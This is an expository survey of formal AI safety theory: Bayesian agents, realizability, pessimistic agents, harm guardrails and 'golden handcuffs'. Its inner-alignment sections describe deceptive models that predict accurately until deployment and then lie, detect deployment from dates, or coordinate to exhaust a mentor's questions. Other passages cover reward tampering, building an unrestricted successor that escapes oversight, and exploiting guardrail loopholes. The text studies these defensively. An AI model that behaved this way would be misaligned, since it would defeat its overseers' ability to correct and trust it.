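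Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's beliefs give positive probability to what the others really do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. The players' strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding a reasonably large model class that satisfies the condition is the *grain of truth problem*.

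There are small examples of classes that contain the truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Kalai and Lehrer gave for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to defect in round 50 does best to start defecting in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. Whatever prior the players start with, their best strategies are in the class. The class is infinite and contains the truth, unlike the finite class used by the two robots in the corridor.

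Larger classes run into impossibility results. John Nachbar proved that in repeated games like matching pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response within the class.
- For every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomizing one would pick with more than some fixed probability.

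A mentor can also adapt to the agent. In Kosoy's theorem, the mentor's behavior depends only on the current state. But a person who watches a robot for months learns when it usually asks for help, and may stop paying attention at the stairs because the robot has always asked for help there. Unless the state includes the person's changing expectations of the robot, no model in the finite class describes this mentor.

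### Reflective oracles

The main line of progress uses a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether another program will produce a certain output with a probability above some threshold, even if that other program consults the same oracle. A program can also ask about itself, which would normally lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to print A or B, then print the one the oracle says is less likely. Either definite answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. If it gives each answer half the time, the program is equally likely to print A or B, so there is no contradiction.

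Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used such an oracle to build a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, say it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. It escapes Nachbar's result because it violates the fourth condition. Even when the players do not know the game, those that act on models drawn at random from their posterior end up playing nearly best responses.

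This solves a problem that had been open for decades, but its conditions are demanding. The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. All players must also use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that, except perhaps among members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The solution also depends on exact ties. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly equal value, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs destroy such ties. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can adjust beliefs until the values match. The theorem therefore still holds,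 but their answer would be little help with robots whose payoffs are noisy.

Meulemans and colleagues replace the oracle with a universal predictor that can reason consistently about worlds where other agents use the same predictor. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Kosoy and Pathak still described the grain of truth problem as open in October 2026, despite "some recent progress using reflective oracles". They ask for a "general and natural" class, so the disagreement is probably about whether a class that depends on a shared oracle counts as natural.

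Researchers who study existing systems usually just assume the property. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that language-model agents that sample from a posterior over their opponents' strategies eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes a grain of truth, among other things, and excludes a family of games in which learning and optimal play conflict. Kang also simulated five repeated games with an open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, and the results matched the theory's predictions. But the simulations had copies of one model play each other, which makes the assumption more likely to hold.

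### Predicting only what matters

Perhaps it is too strict to require a model to be true of the whole environment. When the robot decides whether to push a door, it needs to know if there are stairs behind it, but not what the accountants are discussing in the next room or how its own processor works. If a model leads the robot to the right decision at every door, its errors about everything else do no harm. A class might easily contain such a model even though it has no chance of containing one that is entirely true.

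This is a sensible standard for models, but Bayes' rule doesn't use it. Suppose plan A has the stairs in the right place but is slightly wrong about lunchtime traffic in the corridors, while plan B is right about the traffic and wrong about the stairs. If plan A's log loss is 0.01 nats higher per observation and the two plans start with equal weight, plan A's posterior falls below 0.001 after about 690 observations. With η = 0.001, an agent like Kosoy's then deletes the only plan that has the stairs in the right place. A designer could tell the agent to ignore the traffic, but someone would have to know in advance which observations bear on safety.

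Kusum's work suggests a better way to do this, at least for prediction. Suppose that in a long sequence of bits, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. No computable model describes the whole sequence. Kusum applies the partial rule wherever it makes a prediction and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this patched model is in the predictor's class, and its total advantage over the predictor is at most 0.69 nats for each bit needed to describe the patch, plus a constant. The predictor therefore learns the rule without a true model of the rest. But the predictor only observes a sequence, and if the rule were about what happens after a fall, learning it from examples would be too late.

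### Choosing the environments in training

Another defense is that the designer has some control over which environments the agent prepares for. Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger argued about this in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learning process selects a model with its own aims that predicts well until a false prediction would do the most damage. Cohen's theorem limits that danger, assuming the true mentor has positive prior weight.

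Kosoy suggested a version for neural networks. The designer draws artificial environments from a broad prior that favors simple ones, and trains a network to predict in all of them. The network gets a small reward for an accurate prediction, a penalty for a badly overconfident one, and zero for asking for help. Suppose it then runs in n such environments, each for as long as it will eventually be deployed, and never fails. Its probability of failing in another environment drawn from the same prior is then of order 1/n. Kosoy admitted that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but not an exponential amount.

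Hubinger replied that realizability "basically doesn't help" here. The existence of a correct model is "cold comfort" if training finds a deceptive one more easily. For instance, a deceptive model with access to internet text could infer the year and behave well until it was deployed.

Kosoy answered that the network would see no real text in training, and argued that it could not tell deployment from training if the real world is one more draw from the prior. Hubinger thought it would be impossible to prevent a competitive system from telling them apart. Kosoy said that the disagreement was then about realizability, and no longer about the difference between neural networks and ideal Bayesian agents. Hubinger agreed that, on Kosoy's definition of realizability, "that's where the difficulty is", and doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

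The safety guarantee depends on how much prior weight the real building has. If failures have probability 1/n on average over the prior and the real building has prior weight w, the probability of failure in that building is at most 1/(nw). With 10,000 flawless training runs and a weight of one in a thousand, this gives a useful bound of 10 percent. With a weight of one in a million, the bound is 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the building is not in the prior at all, there is no bound. Choosing the training environments helps only if the designer can make real buildings likely under the prior, or can make the real building more like the training ones, for example by locking the door to the stairs.

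Koen Holtman, another commenter, raised a different problem. Cohen's agent consults only the most probable models in its class. Holtman imagined ten billion models of the mentor with equal prior weight, all of which had predicted equally well so far, and an agent that consults 10,000 of them. The true model then has a one-in-a-million chance of being consulted, and the models consulted instead may all recommend the same disastrous action. The problem disappears if the agent consults all ten billion. Cohen replied that a low enough cutoff can make the true model as likely as desired to stay among those the agent consults. Holtman regarded the result as progress, but said it might be unrealistic to require a finite class that contains the real policy.

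### Size, membership and nearness

The two parts of that requirement can fail separately. Suppose the robot slips on the landing with probability 0.137 each time it crosses, and its model class contains 99 slip probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. This class is finite but doesn't contain the true probability. But the nearest model, 0.14, has a KL divergence of about 0.00004 nats from the truth per crossing, so the robot would have to cross the landing about 27,000 times before the error added up to one nat.

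Now let the class contain every slip probability from 0 to 1, and suppose the cleaners wax the landing once a week. The robot slips with probability 0.9 on waxing day and 0.01 on the other six days. This class is uncountable, but it still doesn't contain the truth, because every model in it has the same slip probability every day. The best model again has a slip probability of about 0.137, which is the correct average over the week. Its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.3 nats per crossing, roughly 8,000 times as large as before, and it underestimates the slip probability on waxing day by a factor of more than six.

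Making the class infinite did not add the true model to it, and the finite class came much closer to the truth. A class's size, whether it contains the true model, and how far its nearest model is from the truth are separate questions. That distance also depends on how it is measured, since a model can be close on average over the week but far off on the one day when the robot is likely to fall.

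## Replacing the number of models with prior weight

A designer who fears that a model class omits the true model can keep adding models. The class can even be countably infinite, because a Bayesian agent can give the first model a prior weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every model then has positive weight, and the total never exceeds 1. Since the number of models, N, is infinite for such a class, theorems about it instead use w, the prior weight of the true model.

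### From ln N to ln(1/w)

The logarithmic limit on a Bayesian agent's prediction loss also holds for an infinite class. The agent predicts with a *mixture*, the average of its models' forecasts weighted by their probabilities. If the true model has prior weight w, the mixture gives every sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true model gives it, because the true model contributes that much and the other models' contributions can't be negative. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true model's by at most ln(1/w) nats, which is ln N when N models have equal weights.

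In an infinite class, a model's weight usually depends on the length of its description. Suppose every model is a program, written in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If a program of K bits has weight w = 2^(−K), the weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/w) is K ln 2, or about 0.69K. For a building whose exact model takes 1,000 bits, ln(1/w) is about 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per observation over a million observations. When the class contains every environment that a program can simulate, these weights form a *universal prior*, the kind of prior AIXI uses.

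Avoiding irreversible harm is still harder than prediction, because a deletion threshold like Kosoy's must be small compared with w itself. For the 1,000-bit building, w is about 10^(−301).

### Assuming the worst of the plausible models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a countable class of models and a mentor. At each step, the agent selects models in descending order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across the selected models.

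Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it relies on the mentor for exploration. It has a second countable class, which contains models of the mentor. At each step, it samples an environment model and a mentor model from its posteriors. If the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled environment than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, the real mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

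The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance the robot rolling onto the top stair. Cohen and Hutter assume that the class contains every model that runs within certain limits of time and memory, that the true environment is one of them, and that a program can recognize E fast enough to stay within the same limits. Then the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at most

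(1−β) / (c·w),

where c is a positive constant that depends on E. To keep this probability below δ, the designer needs β to be at least 1 − δcw. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, or that it is bad.

The proof uses a model, called the ruin model here, that matches the real building exactly until the robot rolls onto the top stair and gives zero reward forever after. This model is in the class because adding a check for E to a permitted program gives another permitted program. The proof defines c so that the ruin model's prior weight is cw. Until E happens, the ruin model and the true model make identical predictions, so the ruin model's posterior stays c times the true model's. While the agent consults the ruin model, any policy that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The agent can go wrong only if the ruin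 model's posterior falls to 1−β or below, which is unlikely because the true model's posterior rarely falls far below its prior.

In the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents, a contrived environment with paradise at the bottom of the stairs forced the robot to go down them. Here an equally contrived environment keeps the robot away. A list of forty ordinary floor plans contains neither environment, so the theorem about the pessimistic agent does not cover it. Enlarging the class makes this agent safer because its goal no longer requires it to do well in every model.

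The required β is extremely close to 1. If the true model takes 100 bits, the check for E adds 20, and δ is 1 percent, then 1−β must be at most 0.01 × 2^(−120), or about 7.5×10^(−39).

Cohen and Hutter reply that w is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could first act alone for a long time, and the resulting posterior would serve as the new prior. This would help with w but not with c, because the mentor never rolls onto the stairs, so the agent would see nothing in that period that distinguishes the ruin model from the true one. If the true model's posterior rises to 1/2, the ruin model's is still 2^(−21), and 1−β must be below 5×10^(−9).

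They also give an informal reason to expect such an agent to outperform people. Roughly, a 99 percent pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it is more than 99 percent sure of, and people often overlook such patterns. But at β = 0.99 the theorem's bound is 0.01 divided by the ruin model's prior weight, which is below 1 only if that weight is more than 1 percent. Fewer than a hundred models can have that much weight, so the theorem gives this agent almost no protection.

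In the long run, the pessimistic agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove no rate for any of these results, so there is no bound on how long the agent may keep asking for help.

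### Why the true model keeps its weight

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fact about posteriors to design a guardrail rather than an agent. With probability at least 1−δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δw. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

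If the true model has posterior q, and the next observation x has probability p(x) under the true model and m(x) under the mixture, then by Bayes' rule the new posterior is q·p(x)/m(x). Its reciprocal is (1/q)·m(x)/p(x). To average this over x under the true model, we multiply each term by p(x), which cancels the denominator, and sum. The result is 1/q times the sum of m(x) over the observations with p(x) > 0. That sum is at most 1, so the reciprocal of the posterior never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

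By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that never rises on average. If the price had a probability above δ of reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w, where w is the model's prior weight, so it reaches 1/(δw) with probability at most δ. For N equally weighted models, this bound equals the ηN risk from Kosoy's deletion rule, with η = δ/N.

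In general, this can't be improved. Suppose the true model has only one rival. The first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true model and with certainty under the rival, and all later observations are fair coin tosses under both models. Then with probability δ, the true model loses nearly all of its weight after the first observation, and later observations can't restore it because both models assign them the same probabilities.

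To bound the probability of harm, Bengio and colleagues rank the models by posterior. They count a model as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that model and all the models ranked above it. Any model with a posterior of at least α is therefore plausible. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1−δ the true model is plausible at every step, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible models. For the 1,000-bit building and δ = 1 percent, α has to be below 10^(−303).

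The guardrail experiment uses a ten-armed slot machine that can explode. Each arm has a visible string of ten random zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden string of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both strings have a 1, and each payout is that average plus random noise. The machine explodes and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward to expect from the best arm. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden strings and plays for at most 25 steps.

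Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and several limits on the permitted risk. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the harm estimates over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Even a guardrail given the hidden string allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per step, since taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

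Here w is 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5 percent needs α below 0.00005, and above α = 1/1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing. For large α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But the overestimates came mostly from the safer arms, and for arms with a true explosion risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low. This was also an easy case, because the model class was finite, contained the true model, and was small enough for exact calculation.

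The bound limits how often the guardrail underestimates harm, but not how much it overestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues list overestimation first among their open problems, and point out that some simple models may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution without a worst-case calculation. Its agent maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

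An override enforces this by having a mentor take the next action whenever the best expected value the agent can find is −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent ruin is enough to trigger the override, even if the agent expects a perfect outcome otherwise.

The agent also learns from one or more mentors by handing over control at random times. At step t, it does so with probability t^(−1/3), for (ln t)/(6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors still control about 70 percent of the steps around step one million, and about 4 percent around step 10^12.

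In return, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret rate, which the pessimistic agent lacks. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps among the first T on which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The best mentor here means the best one that the agent has a non-negligible chance of choosing. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure does not count lasting damage from earlier mistakes, which the safety theorem has to address.

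The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognize. For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides, from the history, whether E has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E by its own choice before a mentor has caused it. Unlike the earlier bounds, this holds with certainty, and it holds simultaneously for every event that meets the condition.

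The proof again relies on ruin models. A program can simulate any environment that fits the history, run a second program that detects E, and switch the reward to −L forever when E happens. Whatever the environment is, this adds only the length of the detecting program plus a constant to the simulation's length. So when E first happens, the universal prior gives permanent ruin a probability of at least about 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, this lowers the expected value to −1, however good the other forecasts are. The agent does not choose an action with that value if a better one is available, and if none is, the mentor takes over.

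The prior weight of the true environment, w, does not appear in this argument. The proof never uses the assumption that the class contains the true environment, so this half of the result holds even if realizability fails. Only the performance half depends on w, mostly through ln(1/w). The expected number of safety overrides, for example, is at most L·ln(1/w)/(1−γ). With L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and a 1,000-bit environment, this bound is about 71 million steps. If the true environment were missing from the class, the agent would still respect precedent but might keep calling its mentor forever.

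The exponential growth now comes from the event instead of the environment. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, and the bound on the agent's squared shortfall contains the term 6(L+1)²T^(2/3). Even if C were zero, an event that takes a 10-bit program to recognize would need L = 1,024, and a program that recognizes a real accident would be far longer than 10 bits. With L = 1,024, T would have to be about 2.5×10^26 steps for this one term to average 0.01 per step, which corresponds to a typical shortfall of 0.1. At one step per second, that is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. As with Kosoy's bound, the agent may do much better than this.

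### Is the class of all computable models innocuous?

Cohen and Hutter say that the class of semicomputable models, which includes every environment a program can simulate, is large enough to make realizability "innocuous". This is reasonable as a claim about whether the class contains the true environment. Physicists can, in principle, compute the predictions of known laws as precisely as they like, and any floor plan anyone could write down is in the class. The main exception is an environment that contains agents as powerful as the learner.

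But a model class that contains the true environment is only useful if the agent can compute with it. No computer can calculate the posterior under a universal prior. The time and memory limits in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem make each model computable, but the agent still has to run very many of them. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by enumerating every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to the planning horizon. With five actions, two observations, two rewards, γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 1 percent, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about 10^597 sequences. They accept intractability in exchange for generality and hope that better approximations of Bayesian reasoning will reduce the computation required.

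Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the posterior, but they warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimate. In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a predictor trained this way and acknowledge that even the exact posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. It is unclear what w means for a network. The theorems require the exact posterior to stay above δw, and a network that rounds the true model's probability from 10^(−303) to zero has removed that model from the class.

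Confidence about the distant future is another weak point. A model in which everything goes well until step 10^100 and then collapses is barely longer than the true model, and no observation before that step counts against it. The latest date that a program can specify also grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that a universal predictor's confidence that "all future rewards will be non-negative" can therefore converge more slowly than any computable function.

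They avoid this problem by considering only the near future. Suppose no reward is ever negative. If the mixture gives probability a to a negative next reward, it loses at least a nats on average at that step. Its total loss is at most ln(1/w) on average, so the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is also at most ln(1/w). For the 1,000-bit environment, the agent should expect fewer than 70,000 steps on which it gives a negative next reward a probability above 1 percent. That is enough for their theorems, because discounting makes distant rewards nearly worthless. But the agent's confidence about the near future doesn't show whether today's action will cause harm in ten thousand steps.

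### New events and harmful events

Pessimism and the golden handcuffs both protect against unprecedented events, including many harmless ones, such as the first ride in a new lift. Even the millionth step is unprecedented in a way that a short program can recognize, so with a large enough L the golden-handcuffs agent would call its mentor at that step. A more serious problem is that if a good result requires something no mentor could achieve, the agent will not achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification can show them to be safe.

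A harmful event can also have a harmless precedent. If the mentor once pushed a cleaning cart down the ramp when nobody was there, the event "a cart goes down the ramp" is no longer new, and the robot may push one down when someone is there. The narrower event "a cart goes down the ramp towards a person" is still new, but describing it takes a longer program and therefore a larger L or a β closer to 1. Since the theorems cover all sufficiently simple events, nobody has to write the description, as long as a short one exists.

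Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism would also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number is entered, and in another it is how satisfied the operator really is. Both models fit the data until somebody tampers with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might experiment to find out which is right, but a pessimistic agent that consults both expects little reward from tampering, because under the second model the operator would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for pessimism and say the argument needs more rigor.

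The mentor must also be safe, including in situations the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem, and they also note that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which could leave a mentor who then takes over unable to stop the successor. Building such a successor would presumably be unprecedented, but the theorem helps only if a short enough program can recognize that act.

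### Models that mislead at a chosen moment

A rich class also contains deceptive models, the source of the inner alignment problem. Some are the true model with an added switch that triggers false predictions, which makes them slightly longer than the true model and gives them less prior weight. The more worrying ones are short programs that simulate a world with intelligent inhabitants, who work out that someone is using their world for predictions and predict accurately until they can gain by lying. If such a program is shorter than the true model, it starts with more weight and keeps that lead as long as it predicts equally well.

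Using the worst forecast removes much of the danger from deceptive models. A deceptive model does harm by making a disastrous action look safe, and this fails as long as the agent or guardrail also consults the true model. With golden handcuffs, a deceptive model can predict a reward of at most 1, which can't outweigh a plausible −L. Deceptive models can still predict dangers that don't exist, and then the agent stops or asks for help.

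A weaker use of the posterior lacks this protection. A common safeguard penalizes an agent for straying from a model of a trusted person, as measured by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this safeguard becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. A predictor with a broad prior gives some probability to actions the person would never take, so an agent can stay close to the predictor while acting unlike the person. The paper's experiment with a language model suggests that the problem could matter in practice.

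In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched an algorithm that limits how many questions deceptive models can cause when the mentor is deterministic and has two possible actions. The agent starts by discarding all models with prior weight below w. It then compares the remaining weight behind each action and asks the mentor only if the two differ by no more than m, the total prior weight of all deceptive models, and neither is zero. While the total remaining weight is well above m, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one model, and since every model has weight at least w, there are at most about m/w such questions. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w. If w is 2^(−1000) and m is 2^(−990), the agent needs about 2,000 questions instead of something like 2^1000.

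Paul Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic mentors, but thought there was a significant probability that m/w is 2^100 or more. If the models are a trillion bits long, a deceptive one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. There would then be about 2^100 deceptive models shorter than the intended one, if only because anyone can pad a short program with useless bits.

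Cohen thought that the shortest deceptive model was probably longer than the true one, because a convincing deceptive model has to compute both the truth and when to give a false output. The part that computes the truth should therefore be a shorter model by itself. Christiano answered that a part of a program can need a longer description than the whole. For example, a program that generates a second program and runs it can be much shorter than the second program written out in full.

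Cohen also argued that a single question would expose many deceptive models at once. To use up the questions the mentor is willing to answer, the models would have to lie at different moments, but each would prefer the moment best for itself, and many would therefore choose the same one. Evan Hubinger suspected that they could coordinate. Christiano pointed out that if there are as many competent deceptive models as questions the mentor will answer, say a billion, the agent should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for a lie. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter later argued more generally that advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction, and responded to several scenarios in which an imitator contains a dangerous subroutine.

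Kosoy first argued that m/w could be very large only if we were probably living in such a simulation, then withdrew the argument. A deceptive model can save bits because it accounts for the agent being in a situation worth attacking, which the true model has to specify separately. To remove this advantage, Kosoy proposed a prior that weights the laws of physics by how short their description is, and the rules that locate the agent within them by how easy they are to compute. Christiano was wary of any plan that depends on writing down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any remaining gap between the written prior and the right one. Kosoy expected most such gaps to change m and w by similar amounts.

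## Covering an infinite class with finitely many models

Prior weight doesn't help with an uncountable class. If the robot's slip probability can be any number between 0 and 1 and the prior spreads its weight evenly, each value has weight w = 0, so a bound that contains 1/w is infinite. But the robot has little need for the exact value, so a finite selection of models might be enough, as long as every model in the class is close to one of them.

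Such a selection is a *cover*. A finite set of models covers a class at distance ζ if every model in the class is within ζ of some model in the set. The *covering number* is the size of the smallest such set. A convenient distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two slip probabilities, it is the difference between them.

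Suppose the robot's building has ten landings, each with its own unknown slip probability. The ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 form a grid of step 0.1, and every slip probability is within 0.05 of one of them. Combining the grids for all ten landings gives a cover with N = 10^10 models. The natural logarithm of N is only 23, but N^6 is 10^60. With the same inputs as before, Kosoy's worst-case bound on regret would fall to 0.1 only after about 3×10^67 steps, and the grid would need to be much finer than this one.

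### From model error to harm

Suppose that after every history and action, the nearest model's distribution for the next observation is within ζ of the true one, meaning that the two overlap except for a share of at most ζ. If the same agent runs once in the real building and once in the model, a construction called coupling uses this overlap to match the random draws, so that both runs produce the same first observation with probability at least 1−ζ. If they do, the agent has the same history in both runs and chooses its next action in the same way, so the argument applies again at the next step.

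The probability that the two runs ever differ over H steps is therefore at most Hζ. If the robot falls in one run but not the other, the runs must have differed, so the probability of a fall in the real building is at most Hζ higher than in the model.

The factor H reflects how error can actually accumulate over H steps. Suppose that on every step the robot has a 10^(−4) chance of falling into a trap, and that the nearest model in the cover rounds this chance to zero. The two distributions differ by only 10^(−4). After 1,000 steps, the probability that the robot has fallen is 9.5 percent, just below the bound Hζ of 10 percent. After 10^5 steps, the probability that it has not fallen is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, while the risk under the model is still zero.

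The agent does not correct this error from experience before falling into the trap. Each safe step is slightly more probable under the model without the trap, so all the evidence up to that point favors the wrong model.

An agent that acts once a second for a year takes about 3.2×10^7 steps. If model error may add at most 1 percent to its probability of doing harm, ζ must be at most about 3×10^(−10). A uniform grid then needs about 1.6 billion values for each landing, so covering ten landings takes about 10^92 models, which is still only 212 nats of uncertainty.

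Lengthening the horizon, the usual way to make a bound like Kosoy's informative when N is large, does not work here because N grows with the horizon too. Even with a single landing and a harm budget of 1 percent, the grid needs 50H values. The required horizon grows as N^6 ln N, so H would have to exceed a multiple of (50H)^6, which is impossible. A grid that is denser near zero needs only on the order of √H values, but N^6 is then still of order H³. Even the average-case bound, which grows as N² ln N, grows faster than H. Applying Kosoy's theorem directly to a cover therefore fails at every horizon, though a bound that grew only with ln N would still work.

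### Safe actions in neighboring models

Another obstacle remains however fine the cover is. In Kosoy's theorem, the mentor may take only actions that preserve the best attainable long-run value, which is defined in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the horizon becomes infinite. An arbitrarily small change in the environment can change which actions preserve this value.

Suppose both doors now lead back to the robot's own floor, except that the right-hand door drops the robot down the stairs with probability q. If q is zero, both doors are safe. If q is 10^(−12), the left door preserves a long-run value of 1 and the right door reduces it to 1−10^(−12), so only the left door is safe. A mentor who sometimes uses the right-hand door therefore meets Kosoy's condition when q is zero and violates it when q is 10^(−12), though no one could tell the two cases apart by pushing the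 doors for a lifetime.

The definition gives even stranger results if every action carries some risk. Suppose pushing the left door drops the robot with probability 10^(−12) and pushing the right door drops it with probability 1/2. Over an infinite future, the robot will fall whatever it does, so the best attainable long-run value is 0. Pushing the right door also has a long-run value of 0, so it preserves the best attainable value and counts as safe, and a mentor may push it half the time.

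The theorem still holds in this building, but its bound becomes useless because t, which measures the loss from recoverable errors, rises to 10^12. The bound is vacuous until the horizon is much longer than 10^12 steps, and by then even the most careful robot would probably have fallen. Real buildings pose the same problem, since nearly every action in them carries some tiny risk.

Kosoy's algorithm has the same sensitivity. It delegates when a surviving model assigns exactly zero probability to the mentor taking the action. If a cover rounds that zero up to 10^(−12), the robot pushes the door without asking. If the cover rounds a true probability of 10^(−12) down to zero, a single push by the mentor permanently eliminates the model.

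The natural fix is to define safety by a quantity that changes gradually, such as expected harm over a fixed number of steps, and to require a margin below the limit. If a policy's margin in the nearest model is more than model error can add to that quantity, the policy also stays below the limit in the real environment.

### Dynamics drawn from a Gaussian process

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind for an infinite class. Their agent controls a system whose state is a list of d numbers, such as positions and speeds. An unknown function, the *dynamics*, maps the current state and action to the next state, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added at every step. The agent learns in episodes of T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and c. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at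 most a limit D.

Someone resets the system between episodes, but the cost limit applies to every episode, including the first, so the agent isn't allowed to crash freely to learn about crashes.

The agent models the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a mean function, the best guess before learning, and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. With a typical kernel, measuring how the car responds at one steering angle also reduces uncertainty about its response at similar angles. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute a new mean from the measurements, with an error band around it that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere.

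The kernel also defines a norm, which measures how strongly and abruptly a function departs from the mean. Gentle departures have a small norm, and for smooth kernels a function with a sudden jump has an infinite one. Vignola and colleagues assume that each of the d coordinates of the true dynamics has a norm of at most B relative to the prior mean, and that the agent knows B. The functions that satisfy this bound form an uncountable, infinite-dimensional class. The guarantee still requires realizability, because the true dynamics must be in this class, and it fails if B is too small.

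They also assume that at least one policy is safe from the start, meaning that its expected cost stays below D by some margin Δ under all dynamics consistent with the prior knowledge. In practice, this knowledge could come from recorded data or a simulator.

### How many draws are enough

Before learning starts, the agent draws M functions from the Gaussian process and uses them as its list of models. The theorem requires at least one of them to be within ζ of the true dynamics in every coordinate and at every input. The lemma on how many functions to draw comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025).

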